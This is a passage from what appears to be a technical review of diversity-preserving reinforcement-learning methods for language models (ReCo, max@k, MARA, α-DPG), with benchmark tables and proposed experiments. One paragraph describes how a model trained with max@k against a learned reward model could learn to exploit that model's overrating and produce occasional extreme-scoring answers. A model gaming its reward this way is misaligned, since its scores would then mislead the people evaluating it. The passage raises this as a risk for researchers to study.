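| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 46.2% | 57.5% |

ReCo beat GRPO with all three models, but on Llama it still did worse than the untrained model. N-gram measures of diversity in the training samples stayed near their starting values under ReCo, whereas under GRPO the samples became steadily more alike. However, ReCo's training reward also rose more slowly, so comparing the two at the same step favors ReCo. It would be fairer to compare checkpoints with the same reward. N-gram measures also can't show whether the solutions used different methods, although ReCo's higher pass@64 suggests that some of the variety was useful.

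### Rewarding the best of several answers

If a user will draw k answers and keep the best, training can reward the model for the best of k answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses the objective max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. For every prompt, the method draws at least k answers, forms all possible groups of k, and credits each answer with the highest reward in every group it belongs to.

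Max@k reduces the pressure to repeat a success. Suppose a model writes eight answers, k is 4 and rewards are 0 or 1. If five answers are correct, every group of four contains at least one of them, so all eight answers get the same credit and the weights don't change. Ordinary GRPO would still make the five correct answers more likely. Max@k therefore avoids further training on mostly solved problems, much as Chen and colleagues did when they trained only on problems where every answer was wrong.

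The experiments used programming tasks, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The ordinary runs and the max@k run reused each batch of samples the same number of times.

| | CodeContests, 1 sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
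| Ordinary training, one pass through the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary training, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Max@k training, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, max@k training avoided the small loss at 128 samples, but its single-sample gain was about a third smaller. This advantage isn't general, because on LiveCodeBench ordinary training for four passes did better at both one sample and 128. A higher best-of-128 score also shows only that more problems have at least one good answer, which a model could achieve with one reliable approach to each problem.

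The max@k formula doesn't require an automatic check, but using it with a learned reward model could be risky. An answer that the reward model greatly overrates raises the maximum of every group it joins, while poor answers don't lower it as long as another answer in the group scores well. The model being trained could then learn to produce answers that occasionally get extreme scores, even if most of them score poorly.

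### Would best-of-n be more varied at the same score?

The tests of MARA and MoDA compare modified training with ordinary training or with other diversity methods. They don't include best-of-n from the same reference model at the same average score, so they can't show whether a trained model keeps as much variety as selection does.

Whether selection is a practical alternative to MARA depends on the missing information, which is how widely reward scores vary for a single prompt. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, MARA raised the average training reward by about 4.5 points. If scores for a single prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, best-of-16 would achieve the same gain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would take more than 400 candidates, which is impractical. Measuring the spread would take only a few dozen samples per prompt from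 the untrained model.

Even a method designed for diversity can give less varied answers than selection at the same mean score. In the rainbow example, MARA's optimum and best-of-2 both have a mean score of 1.09, but the entropy is 0.81 nats for MARA and 0.96 for best-of-2. Best-of-2 is more varied partly because it gives green or violet 9% of the time, compared with 3% for MARA. MARA divides its answers more evenly between the two good colours, so someone who wants several good answers might reasonably prefer it despite its lower entropy.

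The comparison is easier with a verifiable reward because the reference model's pass@k can stand in for best-of-k. By this standard, α-DPG with α = 0.25 did better than selection from the reference model at every number of attempts up to 256. Nearly all the solvable theorems stayed solvable, and many became easier. The result may not carry over to learned rewards, which seldom score two good answers equally.

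The most direct test with a learned reward would use distillation. Researchers could train one model on best-of-8 samples drawn only from the original reference model, and another over several rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. They would then sample repeated answers to the same prompts from both models and compare them with best-of-8 answers. If the first model matched best-of-8 in both score and embedding distance while the second was less diverse, the repeated rounds would have caused the loss of diversity. If the first model was also less diverse, the loss would come from imitation itself.
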